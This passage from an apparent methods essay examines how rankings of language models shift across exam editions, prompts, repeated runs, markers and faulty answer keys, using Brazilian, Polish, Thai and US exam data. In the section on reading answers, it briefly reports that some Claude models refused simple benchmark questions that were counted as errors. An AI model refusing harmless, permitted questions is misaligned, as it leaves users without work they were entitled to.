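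The four models with the highest totals on editions 32 and 41 ranked in the order Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama on edition 32. On edition 41 the order was GPT-4o, Claude, Llama, Gemini. Four of the six pairs of models kept their order and two reversed, so tau is $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$.

*Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of small-scale tests for language models, explains that tau can be converted into the share of pairs that keep their order if there are no ties. The share is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs keep their order.

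Ties are common on short papers. The ten bar exams produced 38 tied pairs of models, including three models on 64 and another three on 43 in edition 35 alone. A variant called tau-b allows for them by shrinking the denominator:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_1)(P-T_2)}}$$

Here $P$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs on the two editions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compares rankings of 29 models on native and translated tests, uses tau-b partly for this reason. The other reason is that one model's large jump affects tau-b less than it affects Spearman's correlation, the main alternative, which squares differences in rank.

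For the bar exam, the average tau-b over all 45 pairs of editions is about 0.57, but how often two models swap places depends heavily on how far apart their totals are. Cutting the list of totals at its two widest gaps gives three tiers: Claude and GPT-4o at 83–85%, eight models from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Mistral Large 2 at 67–76%, and four models at 55–61%. The next table shows what happens to a pair of models when one edition replaces another, averaged over the same 45 pairs of editions.

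| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Same order | Reversed | Tied on at least one edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| In different tiers | 56 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| In the same tier | 35 | 52% | 34% | 15% |

The second and third figures in the last row would be about equal if luck alone decided the order within a tier. They are not, so an exam paper gives a little information about how models in the same tier compare. The tiers are based on these same scores, so they look slightly more stable than they would on new papers. Still, the top two models beat the bottom four on every edition.

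### Kendall's W

A second statistic, Kendall's W or the coefficient of concordance, summarises all the editions at once. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses it to check how stable model rankings are under different test conditions. The calculation starts by adding up each model's ranks over the $m$ editions. If the editions agree, some models collect very low sums and others very high ones. If they don't, all the sums end up near the middle. W divides the variance of the $n$ rank sums, $\operatorname{Var}(R)$, by the variance they would have if every edition gave the same order:

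$$W = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{m^2(n^2-1)/12}$$

Over the ten bar exams, Claude's ranks add up to 14 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 130.5, compared with an average of 75 across all the models. W is 0.73 with the usual correction for ties.

W runs from 0 to 1, but $m$ random rankings give about $1/m$ on average, as *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out. The baseline for ten editions is therefore 0.1. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, converts W into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings, $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, to make it easier to compare with other studies. For the bar exams, this average correlation is 0.70.

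Values of 0.57, 0.70 and 0.73 can therefore describe the same table, so a reader who compares one study's tau with another's W may see a difference that doesn't exist. Readers also need the results for individual models to tell whether neighbours often swapped places or a few models moved a long way, because none of these statistics distinguishes the two.

### How much reshuffling chance would produce

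A tau of 0.57 is close to the highest that exams this short can produce, though it seems low for ten editions of the same exam. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks measure, handles a similar problem by drawing small samples from a single test and ranking the models on each. The agreement between those rankings and the full test's ranking is an upper limit, because a different test of the same size as the samples can't be expected to match the full ranking more closely.

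Such a ceiling would be best estimated from the individual answers to the bar exams, but the totals allow a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that each model's true accuracy is its average over the ten editions, and that its scores vary only by chance, depending on which questions an edition includes. If two models' expected scores differ by $d$ questions, and the standard error of the difference is $s$, the better model scores higher with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all 91 pairs gives an expected tau of about 0.57, almost the same as the observed value.

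The match is partly luck, because two flaws in the calculation partly offset each other. The calculation uses the measured averages, which are a little more spread out than the true ones, so the expected tau is somewhat too high. It also treats the models' errors as unrelated, although the models answered the same questions, and this makes the expected tau too low. Still, the exams' length of only 80 questions and the models' similar abilities are enough to explain most of the reshuffling.

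### Models that moved too much

Some models' scores varied more than chance would explain. The next table shows each model's variance across the ten editions divided by the variance expected from the choice of questions, $80p(1-p)$. If a model's scores vary only by chance, this ratio should be about 1, and with ten editions it falls between roughly 0.3 and 2.1 in 95% of cases. All figures are new calculations from the published scores.

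| Model | Overall accuracy | Best and worst place | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 1–2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 1–5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.4% | 2–6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.1% | 3–9 | 2.0 |
| Sabiá 3 | 73.6% | 2–14 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 340B | 73.1% | 2–11 | 1.5 |
| Amazônia AI | 72.0% | 2–13 | 2.5 |
| Grok 2 | 70.5% | 3–12 | 2.3 |
| Perplexity AI | 67.9% | 6–10 | 0.4 |
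| Mistral Large 2 | 67.3% | 7–13 | 0.6 |
| o1-mini | 61.3% | 4–13 | 2.0 |
| Command R+ | 61.3% | 8–14 | 0.6 |
| Reka Core | 60.3% | 7–14 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.6% | 11–14 | 1.2 |

Sabiá 3 came last on edition 32 and tied for third on edition 36. Its ratio of 4.9 is far outside the range expected from chance, and the ratios for Amazônia AI and Grok 2 are slightly outside it.

These ratios still include the edition effect, which can't change the order. After subtracting it, the average variance in the full table is 20.8, compared with 16.3 expected from independent luck. In the terms of the score decomposition, this excess would be the model-by-edition interaction, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. But more than half of the excess comes from one of the 140 scores, Sabiá 3's 37 on edition 32. Without it, the interaction shrinks to about 1.7 points and is no longer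 statistically significant. (Because the models share questions, the true chance figure is probably below 16.3, so a moderate interaction remains possible.)

Sabiá 3 should have scored about 57 on edition 32, judging by its other nine results and how hard that edition was for the other models. It got 20 fewer, a shortfall of almost five standard errors. Either the exam was extraordinarily unsuited to this one model or something went wrong in the testing.

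The details of Sabiá 3's results suggest a fault. Caparroz and colleagues classed each question as easy or difficult by how many users of an exam-preparation site had answered it correctly. On edition 32, the other 13 models all did better on the easy questions, usually by a wide margin, but Sabiá 3 got 45% of the easy questions right and 50% of the difficult ones. Even a model that scores poorly on an exam should do better on its easy questions. If the researchers had compared a little over half of Sabiá 3's answers with the wrong lines of the answer key, the likely result would be a score near 37 and little difference between easy and difficult questions. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

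Contamination doesn't explain the result either. Caparroz and colleagues think Sabiá 3's developer probably trained the model for the bar exam, which should have raised its score on an old edition.

The ENAM, the national exam for future judges, has 80 questions with five options each, so random guessing would average 16 correct answers. Between the first and second editions, Sabiá 3 fell from 51 correct answers to 23, and Mistral Large 2 fell from 33 to 18. Of the other twelve models, eleven improved and one got the same score. On the second edition, Mistral Large 2 answered 17% of the easy questions correctly and 43% of the difficult ones.

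Such errors are easy to make when testing by hand. The researchers sometimes used both Poe and the developer's site for the same model, and the two may not have run it with the same settings. When a model gave no answer, as Gemini often did, they added a sentence to the prompt to force one. Thirteen of the 42 scores on the federal judges' exams also differ by one or two questions between the main text and the appendix. Claude got 61 of 80 questions right on the first ENAM (76%), but the study gives its accuracy as 61% in one place and concludes that no model reached the 70% pass mark.

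Some models could still be relatively better at one edition than another, because models have different strengths. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts benchmark questions by subject, 29.5% of model pairs reversed their order between science questions and questions on art and sports. But an exam's blueprint keeps the mix of subjects fairly constant, so differences between editions would have to come from topics within subjects, where they are probably smaller.

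The best candidate for a real interaction on the bar exam is a slow drift between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Gemini led by 11 questions on edition 32 and trailed by seven on edition 41, with a fairly steady decline in between. Changes in the law could produce this pattern, as could Gemini having memorized more of the older papers, but faults in single papers would not. The drift could also be chance, since a trend this steep would appear by chance in about one pair of models in 250, and this pair is the most striking of the 91 in the table.

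Rerunning edition 32 with Sabiá 3 would show whether the model's score resulted from a fault. Until then, its fifth place overall is doubtful. A score of 57 on that edition would have brought its total to 609 correct answers, two fewer than Gemini in third place.

### What the summary index hides

Caparroz and colleagues don't rank the models by total score. For each edition, they convert every score $X$ into a z-score,

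$$Z = \frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the 14 models on that edition and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. They add up each model's z-scores over the ten editions and rescale the sums so that the best model gets 10 and the worst gets 0.

The first step is sensible, because it removes the edition effect. The rescaling is the problem.

| Model | Correct answers (of 800) | Published index |
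|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 676 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 664 | 9.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 611 | 7.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 593 | 6.51 |
| Sabiá 3 | 589 | 6.29 |
| Nemotron 340B | 585 | 6.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 437 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scores zero on the index even though it answered 54.6% of the questions correctly, which is well above guessing and would have been enough to pass nine of the ten exams. The index's ten points cover only 30 percentage points of accuracy, so one point equals about 2.4 questions per paper. The scale also depends on which models are in the table. If we drop GPT-3.5 Turbo, Reka Core scores zero instead, and Sabiá 3 falls from 6.29 to roughly 5.4 with the same answers.

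The index is reported without a margin of error. A score of 70% over 800 questions has a margin of about ±3 percentage points, or one index point, which is more than the gap between Llama and Nemotron. On a single exam paper, the margin is more than three index points. The index also doesn't show how the order of the models changed. Sabiá 3, with an index of 6.29, came last once and joint second once, and neither Claude, with 10, nor GPT-4o, with 9.53, was reliably ahead of the other.

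Without the raw scores, readers also couldn't have noticed a mistake in another index table. The ENAM table is identical, to the second decimal, to the table for the federal judges' exams. It puts GPT-4o first with 10 and Claude second with 9.24, although Claude did better on both editions of the ENAM. Applying the study's formula to the ENAM scores gives Claude 10 and GPT-4o about 7.1. Mistral Large 2, which is fifth in the printed table, gets 0. The mistake seems to affect only the printed table. The study's final ranking awards 14 points for first place in each type of exam and one for last, and the totals for Claude, GPT-4o and Mistral add up only with their correct places on the ENAM.

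### The case for ranking on a single paper

Many machine-learning researchers would find the Brazilian reshuffling surprising, because rankings in their field have often stayed much the same when the test changed. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people who checked the labels. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images.

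Every model did worse on the new images, but their order hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than sampling error could explain. Of eight ImageNet models in the study's summary table, originally ranked from 1st to 65th, four kept their exact place and two moved by one. The better models increased their lead, as each extra point on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

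Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the order. Suppose that each image has a difficulty $\tau$ (here a number, not Kendall's statistic) and each classifier a skill $s$, and that the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

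This expression always increases with $s$, so the more skilled classifier has the higher expected score on a test of any difficulty. With $\sigma = 1$, classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.2 would score 86% and 80% on a test of average difficulty 0. If the difficulty rose to 0.5, they would score 76% and 69%. Both would lose about ten points, and the gap between them would grow from 6 to 7 points.

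The researchers don't offer this as the true explanation. It assumes what it would need to prove, because it gives each classifier a single skill and so rules out any interaction between model and test. It also describes only expected scores, while scores on a real test include sampling error.

Other studies of image recognition support the result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what benchmark scores can establish, also describes accuracy falling sharply on newer image collections while rankings stayed stable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the main ImageNet-era designs kept the same order even when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images. It concludes that benchmarks contribute to science mainly through rankings,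 not scores.

The evidence for language models supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions of six benchmarks. Most models scored lower, but their rankings stayed largely the same. Rewording is a weaker test of whether rankings hold than a new exam edition, because the reworded questions still cover the same facts.

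*YourBench* (2025) is closer to a new edition. Its software wrote new questions on seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and eight models answered both versions. The study reports that the average scores kept the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 1. But it's unclear whether the models or the subjects kept their order, because the calculation has seven data points and there were seven subjects but eight models. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.30.

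Questions that are too easy can also make two tests rank models differently. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), one set of machine-written questions ranked models in much the same order as the human-written tests, with a correlation of 0.92. On another set, nearly every model scored close to 100%, and these scores had little relation to the scores on the human-written questions.

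### When the order holds

Rankings are much less stable when the task changes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests are meant to predict. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently even on two sets of mathematics problems. The two rankings became much more alike after every model had practised on the type of problem being tested, apparently because some models had been more familiar than others with one of the formats.

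Rewording the test can also change the order of the models. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. After software rewrote, translated, shortened or lengthened the English test texts, the average tau between the new and old rankings was only 0.56. Rankings from repeated rewrites of the same kind agreed better with one another than with the original ranking, so random differences between rewrites were not the main cause of the change.

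A new edition of a professional exam is a milder change than any of these because it keeps the format, the blueprint and usually the style of question. It is closer to Recht and colleagues' new test sets than to a change of task. The main difference from ImageNet is the amount of data. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so each score had a margin of error of at most one point, and the models in the summary table ranged from 24% to 72%. On a bar exam with 80 questions, most of the 14 models have a margin of error of eight to eleven points, and eight of the 14 score within ten points of one another.

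ImageNet models also changed places when their scores were that close relative to the margin of error. On the original images, the top model scored 82.9% and the fourth-place model 82.5%. On the new images both scored 72.2%, but the model that had been fourth ranked first and the original leader ranked third. Someone using the old ranking would have chosen an excellent model, but not necessarily the best one.

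Larger tests of language models show the same limit. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test with 899 questions, compared its full ranking of the top ten models with rankings from random halves of the questions. The average tau was 0.89, and the top model stayed first in 94% of the halves. These figures somewhat overstate how stable rankings are between exam editions, because each half is part of the full test, whereas two editions share few or no questions. Even so, the paper warns against ranking models that are less than about two points apart.

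The order of the 14 models on the Brazilian bar exam would be much more stable if the papers were longer. With 600 questions per paper, the length of the Chinese medical exam, the earlier chance calculation gives an expected tau of about 0.83, up from 0.57. Nearly all the remaining reversals would be between models close together in the ranking. If Claude's true lead over GPT-4o were 1.5 points, as the totals suggest, GPT-4o would still score higher on about one in four of these longer papers.

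## What changes when the same paper is answered again

Some of the changes in ranking on the Brazilian bar exam would probably have happened even if the 14 models had answered the same paper twice. The researchers entered each question once and counted the first answer, but a second attempt might have produced a different one. Even when the questions stay the same, a score can also change with the wording of the prompt, the software that reads the answers, the person who marks an essay or the answer key.

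### Why a second run differs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and software then picks one. When the temperature setting is above zero, the pick is partly random, and one different word early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different final answer. At zero, the software always picks the most probable one, which in theory gives the same answer every time.

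Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word, its answers to the same exam paper often change. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which a server adds up the numbers. That order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites experiments at temperature zero in which such technical differences made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

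The model itself may also have changed. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged names. Kaplan cites a team that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To tell an update from ordinary variation, a researcher has to know how often an unchanged model gives a different answer to the same question. An earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 measured this rate at 2.8% in one comparison and 7.0% in another.

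### Separating the two kinds of noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the answers. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model answers question $i$ correctly. The question variance $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ from one question to another. The run variance $\sigma_r^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If the model answers $n$ questions $K$ times each, the standard error of its average score is

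$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{K}\right)}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. More questions shrink both.

With a single run, the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's average accuracy. Therefore, the ordinary margin of error for one paper already includes the run-to-run noise.

Suppose a paper has 200 questions, and a model always gets 160 right, always gets 20 wrong and gets the other 20 right half the time. The model's expected score is 85%, its question variance is 0.1025 and its run variance is 0.025.

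| Design | Answers to collect | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run | 200 | ±4.9 points |
| 200 questions, five runs | 1,000 | ±4.5 |
| 200 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 questions, one run | 1,000 | ±2.2 |

An interval based only on the differences between the five runs would be about ±1 point. The Brazilian medical table uses this kind of interval.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the score more repeatable without making it a better estimate of the model's ability on the exam in general. In the example, the model might then always get ten of the 20 doubtful questions right and the other ten wrong. It would score 85% every time, but the margin would stay at ±4.9 points however often the researchers repeated the test. Wang saw this on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, where most of the noise came from the questions at a temperature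 of 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

Repeating the paper helps much more when the aim is to compare two models. Pairing already cancels much of the question variance, but not the run variance, because each model's answers vary independently. If both models fit the example above, the gap between their scores would have no question variance, and its margin would be ±3.1 points after one run and ±1.4 after five.

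Real models are less alike than that, but Wang found that variation in a model's answers from run to run usually added more noise to the gap between two models than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks, the gap between two models scoring about 50% must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Comparing the models task by task reduces this to eight points, and also using many runs reduces it to between two and four. Wang's data come mostly from mathematics and programming tests, where models write long answers. Multiple-choice exam results may vary less between runs, so repeating the exam may remove less noise.

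Five total scores are a poor guide to how much a model's results vary between runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, estimates of the run variance from the five totals were about 500 times as variable as estimates from the individual answers. A model can also get the same total twice with different answers if its gains and losses cancel. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o each got the same total in all five runs of the Brazilian medical exam, but this doesn't prove that either model answered every question the same way each time.

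### How repeatable current models are

The best recent data on repeat runs come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026), a Google study that gave 18 models 544 very simple questions six times each. The tasks include counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and at least three out of four people solved the original version of each question.

The researchers used the six answers to each question to calculate the chance that four of them, drawn at random, would all be correct. If a model was right $c$ times out of six, that chance is $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. A model that was right five times would score 83% for a single try but 33% for four out of four. The gap between "at least once" and "every time" is the share of questions on which four runs would give a mixture of right and wrong answers. The last two columns below are new calculations from the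 published scores.

| Model | One try | At least once in four | Every time in four | Mixed results | Run variance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4% | about 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 2.6% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 22% |
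| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 24.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 39% |

(The last column uses the fact that $p_i(1-p_i)$ is always between 25% and 29% of the chance of a mixed result in four runs.)

GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly the same questions wrong every time, so repeating the test would add almost no information about its score. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, unlimited runs would narrow the margin of error by about a fifth, which is useful, but the choice of questions would still be the larger source of error.

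These shares may not apply to professional exams. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it at least once in four attempts, which favours questions with unstable answers. More than half of the questions also include an image, and misreading images caused about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

The study also shows that a model can solve a question in every run and still fail a slightly changed version, such as one that might appear in the exam's next edition. Each question belongs to a family of four versions, which differ in details such as names or layout. Among the top 12 models, in most families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one version and solved the other three in all six runs. The share of families in which a model would answer all four versions correctly in each of four runs was 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 63.0%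 for Claude Opus 5.5.

### The prompt and the reading of the answer

Researchers usually choose one prompt and never find out what another would have given. Messing treats prompt wording as one more source of variance. In simplified form, with $V$ prompts and $K$ runs for each, the variance of a model's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{qv}^2}{nV} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nVK}$$

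Here $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance between prompts, and $\sigma_{qv}^2$ is the variance from prompts that help on some questions and hurt on others. The second term has no $n$ in it, so a longer exam doesn't reduce it and only adding more prompts does.

How much this matters depends on the test. On a sample of MMLU questions, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. That suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which would hardly change the margin of error on a 200-question exam but would double the standard error on a 10,000-question test. Messing also cites a study in which small changes to the order of the answer options moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard.

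The Polish medical study found much larger shifts. Besides testing for contamination, Lasik and colleagues gave 21 models the unmodified exam questions under two set-ups. One used an earlier study's prompt, which included the sample answer "Correct answer is B". The new one left out the sample and, where possible, restricted the output to permitted answer symbols. Because both changes came together, their effects can't be separated.

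Averaged over seven sets of exams, the typical (median) model's score changed by 5.3 points, and 18 of the 21 models did better under the new set-up. The extremes were far larger:

| Model | Exam | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Medical finals, English | 2.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Medical finals, Polish | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| Meditron3-70B | Medical finals, English | 2.6% | 71.9% |
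| Meditron3-70B | Medical finals, Polish | 25.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Medical finals, English | 87.8% | 87.5% |

Lasik and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a bias towards the sample answer. That could explain Meditron's 25.5%, since a model that always chose B would get about a fifth of five-option questions right. It can't explain a score of 2%, which is far worse than guessing. The software probably failed to find an answer in most of the English replies, or the models did not give one in the expected form. Qwen3.5-9B evidently knew the material, because it scored 74% in Polish with the same prompt.

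The top three models kept their places under both set-ups, but Meditron3-70B rose from last to tenth and Qwen3.5-9B from tenth to fourth. In a new count based on the published averages, 22 of the 210 pairs of models changed order, and 17 of those included Meditron or Qwen3.5-9B. A reader of the old table could have concluded that Meditron's medical training had made it much worse.

A test's rules for missing answers can also favour some models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, only Anthropic's models refused any questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs. Counting every refusal, cut-off answer and technical failure as correct would have swapped three neighbouring pairs in the ranking of 18 models.

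The reasoning setting made a bigger difference there than the treatment of refusals. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra reliably solved whole families more often than the older GPT-6 Astra (92.4% against 83.4%). At low effort, the newer model lost at least 18 points and fell behind the older one, which lost only 2.5. Neither order is wrong, but a ranking is incomplete if it doesn't state the reasoning setting, since changing the setting can reverse the order.

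### Who marks an essay

Multiple-choice answers can be marked with just an answer key, but many law exams also have essays, and two qualified examiners may give the same essay different marks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences on a mock version of the Thai bar exam.

Eight models and 42 law students and practitioners answered three questions on civil and commercial law, each worth ten points. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets the human candidates used and didn't tell the examiners that any candidates were models. Three examiners each marked one question for all 50 candidates. All three examiners then marked the same 15 answers from five candidates, as did 26 language models. Every marker had the question, the official grading rules, a model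 solution and the candidate's answer.

Examiner A gave three of the 15 answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. In all three, the candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The grading rules don't specify how to treat that omission. A classed the reasoning as unusable, while B and C classed it as good.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between markers. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for a panel of three leading models. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models, so the examiners agreed about as well as the models wherever the rules were clear. These estimates are rough because there were only 15 answers. The 95% interval for the examiners' 0.36 runs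 from −0.09 to 0.71.

The models' closer agreement doesn't make them more accurate. Twenty-two of the 26 models scored the disputed answers in or near the range that B and C used, and none consistently took A's view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that researchers who pick an AI marker for its agreement with a panel of experts will tend to get the majority's reading, even where the minority's is legitimate.

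A marker's general strictness affects a ranking much less than this kind of disagreement. On the 12 undisputed answers, A averaged 5.5 points, B 6.3 and C 6.1. If A marked every candidate, everyone would lose about the same amount and the order would hardly change. But A's reading of the disputed rule would take four to seven points only from candidates who had left out the citation. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place among the models with 20 points out of 30, and GPT-5.4 Pro was third with 16, so one disputed answer could change that order.

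Repeating the marking with the same AI judge does little to make a score more precise. In a safety test where language models judge other models' replies, Messing found that differences connected with the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Using three judges and three prompts, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49%. Adding two more prompts and eight repeats reduced it only slightly further and cost about 13 times as much.

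In that test and in one of political texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones. The correct intervals would therefore be about two to three times as wide as the usual ones. Kaplan puts the difference in standard errors at 40% to 60%. These figures apply to tests with AI judges, so they shouldn't be used to widen the margins on multiple-choice exams.

### A faulty key looks like a hard paper

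If a share $w$ of the entries in an answer key is wrong, a model with true accuracy $p$ on questions with $m$ options will get an expected score of about

$$p(1-w) + \frac{w(1-p)}{m-1}$$

The second term covers cases where the model's wrong answer matches the wrong key. With four options and 10% of the key wrong, a model that would score 85% with a correct key scores 77%, and one that would score 70% scores 64%. Both drops are larger than the typical effect of an edition on a score, which is about three points in either direction. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the paper was hard.

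The gap between the two models also shrinks, from 15 points to 13. In general, a faulty key multiplies the gap by $1 - wm/(m-1)$. The better model is still expected to score higher as long as this factor is positive, but chance is more likely to reverse the smaller lead.

In an extreme case, the key for the 2017 Spanish residency exam matched only 36% of the answers on which all four models agreed. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had taken the key from two published collections, which they matched to the official questions by text. If the errors were scattered at random, about six in ten entries in the key must have been wrong, and a model that usually gets 75% would have scored about 34%.

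Agreement among the models helps to tell a wrong answer key from a hard paper. Hard questions make models disagree with one another as well as with the key, but a wrong key only makes them disagree with the key. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also had a check that didn't depend on the models, which was to compare the answers in the two collections. These differed on 43 of the 773 questions the collections shared, and 30 of those 43 were from 2017.

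This check works for a whole edition but not for single questions. Even in normal years, 7% to 15% of the unanimous answers didn't match the key, and some of those must be mistakes that all four models made. Dropping every question where the models agree on an answer that differs from the key would remove those mistakes and unfairly raise the models' scores. Using the exam board's final key avoids this problem, as it would have for question 77 of the Brazilian medical exam.

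### Which errors can change the order

As with contamination, the errors most likely to change the order are those that affect some models more than others.

| Source of error | Shared by all models? | Can it reorder them? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | No | Yes, when scores are close | More runs |
| Silent update during the study | No | Yes | Testing all models within a few days and recording versions |
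| Prompt wording | Partly | Yes | Several prompts |
| Unread or missing answers | Rarely | Yes, by many places | Checking replies, especially when a score is below guessing |
| Generally strict examiner | Yes, if one examiner marks everyone | Rarely | The same examiners for every model |
| Dispute over a grading rule | No | Yes | Several examiners and a clearer rule |
| Faulty answer key | Yes, if all models are marked with it | Only by shrinking the gaps | The board's final key |

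The same fault can belong in either group, depending on how the researchers work. If they had used a misaligned answer key for all 14 models on the 32nd Brazilian bar exam, every score would have fallen and the paper would have looked exceptionally hard. If they misaligned the key only for Sabiá 3, as may have happened, only that model's score would have fallen, putting it in last place.

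## Pass marks and percentiles when editions differ in difficulty

Exam boards adjust scores for the difficulty of each paper so that candidates don't fail just because they sat a harder edition. They decide separately what score is good enough to pass. Researchers who report that a model "passed" an exam, or beat 90% of candidates, rely on these procedures, which boards designed for people.

### How boards equate two papers

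If the average score falls from one year to the next, the exam may have been harder or the candidates weaker. Equating is the statistical adjustment that separates these two causes and makes scores from different editions comparable.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the 200-question multiple-choice part of the traditional US bar exam. Albanese (2015), then the NCBE's director of testing, explains that every new paper includes anchor questions, which the NCBE uses to equate the MBE. These questions are repeated word for word from earlier papers and together form a miniature version of the exam. Half were last used in February and half in July, because July candidates are stronger, and the percentage who get a given question right is often 5–10% higher.

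An invented example shows how the anchors work. Both papers below have 200 questions, including the same 40 anchors.

| | Average on whole paper | Standard deviation | Average on anchors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 130 | 20 | 26 | 5 |
| This year | 120 | 22 | 25 | 5 |

This year's candidates got ten fewer questions right. On the anchors, which are identical, they did worse by one question, or a fifth of a standard deviation. A fifth of last year's standard deviation on the whole paper is four questions. Weaker candidates therefore account for four of the ten lost questions and a harder paper for the other six, so 120 correct answers this year are worth 126 on last year's paper. Allowing for the different spread of scores as well, a raw score of $x$ this year is equivalent to

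$$y = 126 + \frac{20}{22}(x-120)$$

on last year's paper. A score of 98 becomes 106, 142 becomes 146, and 186 stays at 186.

The last step is to convert scores to a common scale. If 126 correct answers earned a scaled score of 135 last year, 120 correct answers earn 135 this year. This process links each edition of the MBE to earlier ones, in a chain that goes back to July 1972.

In practice the NCBE replaces the straight line with item response theory, which models the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly:

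$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

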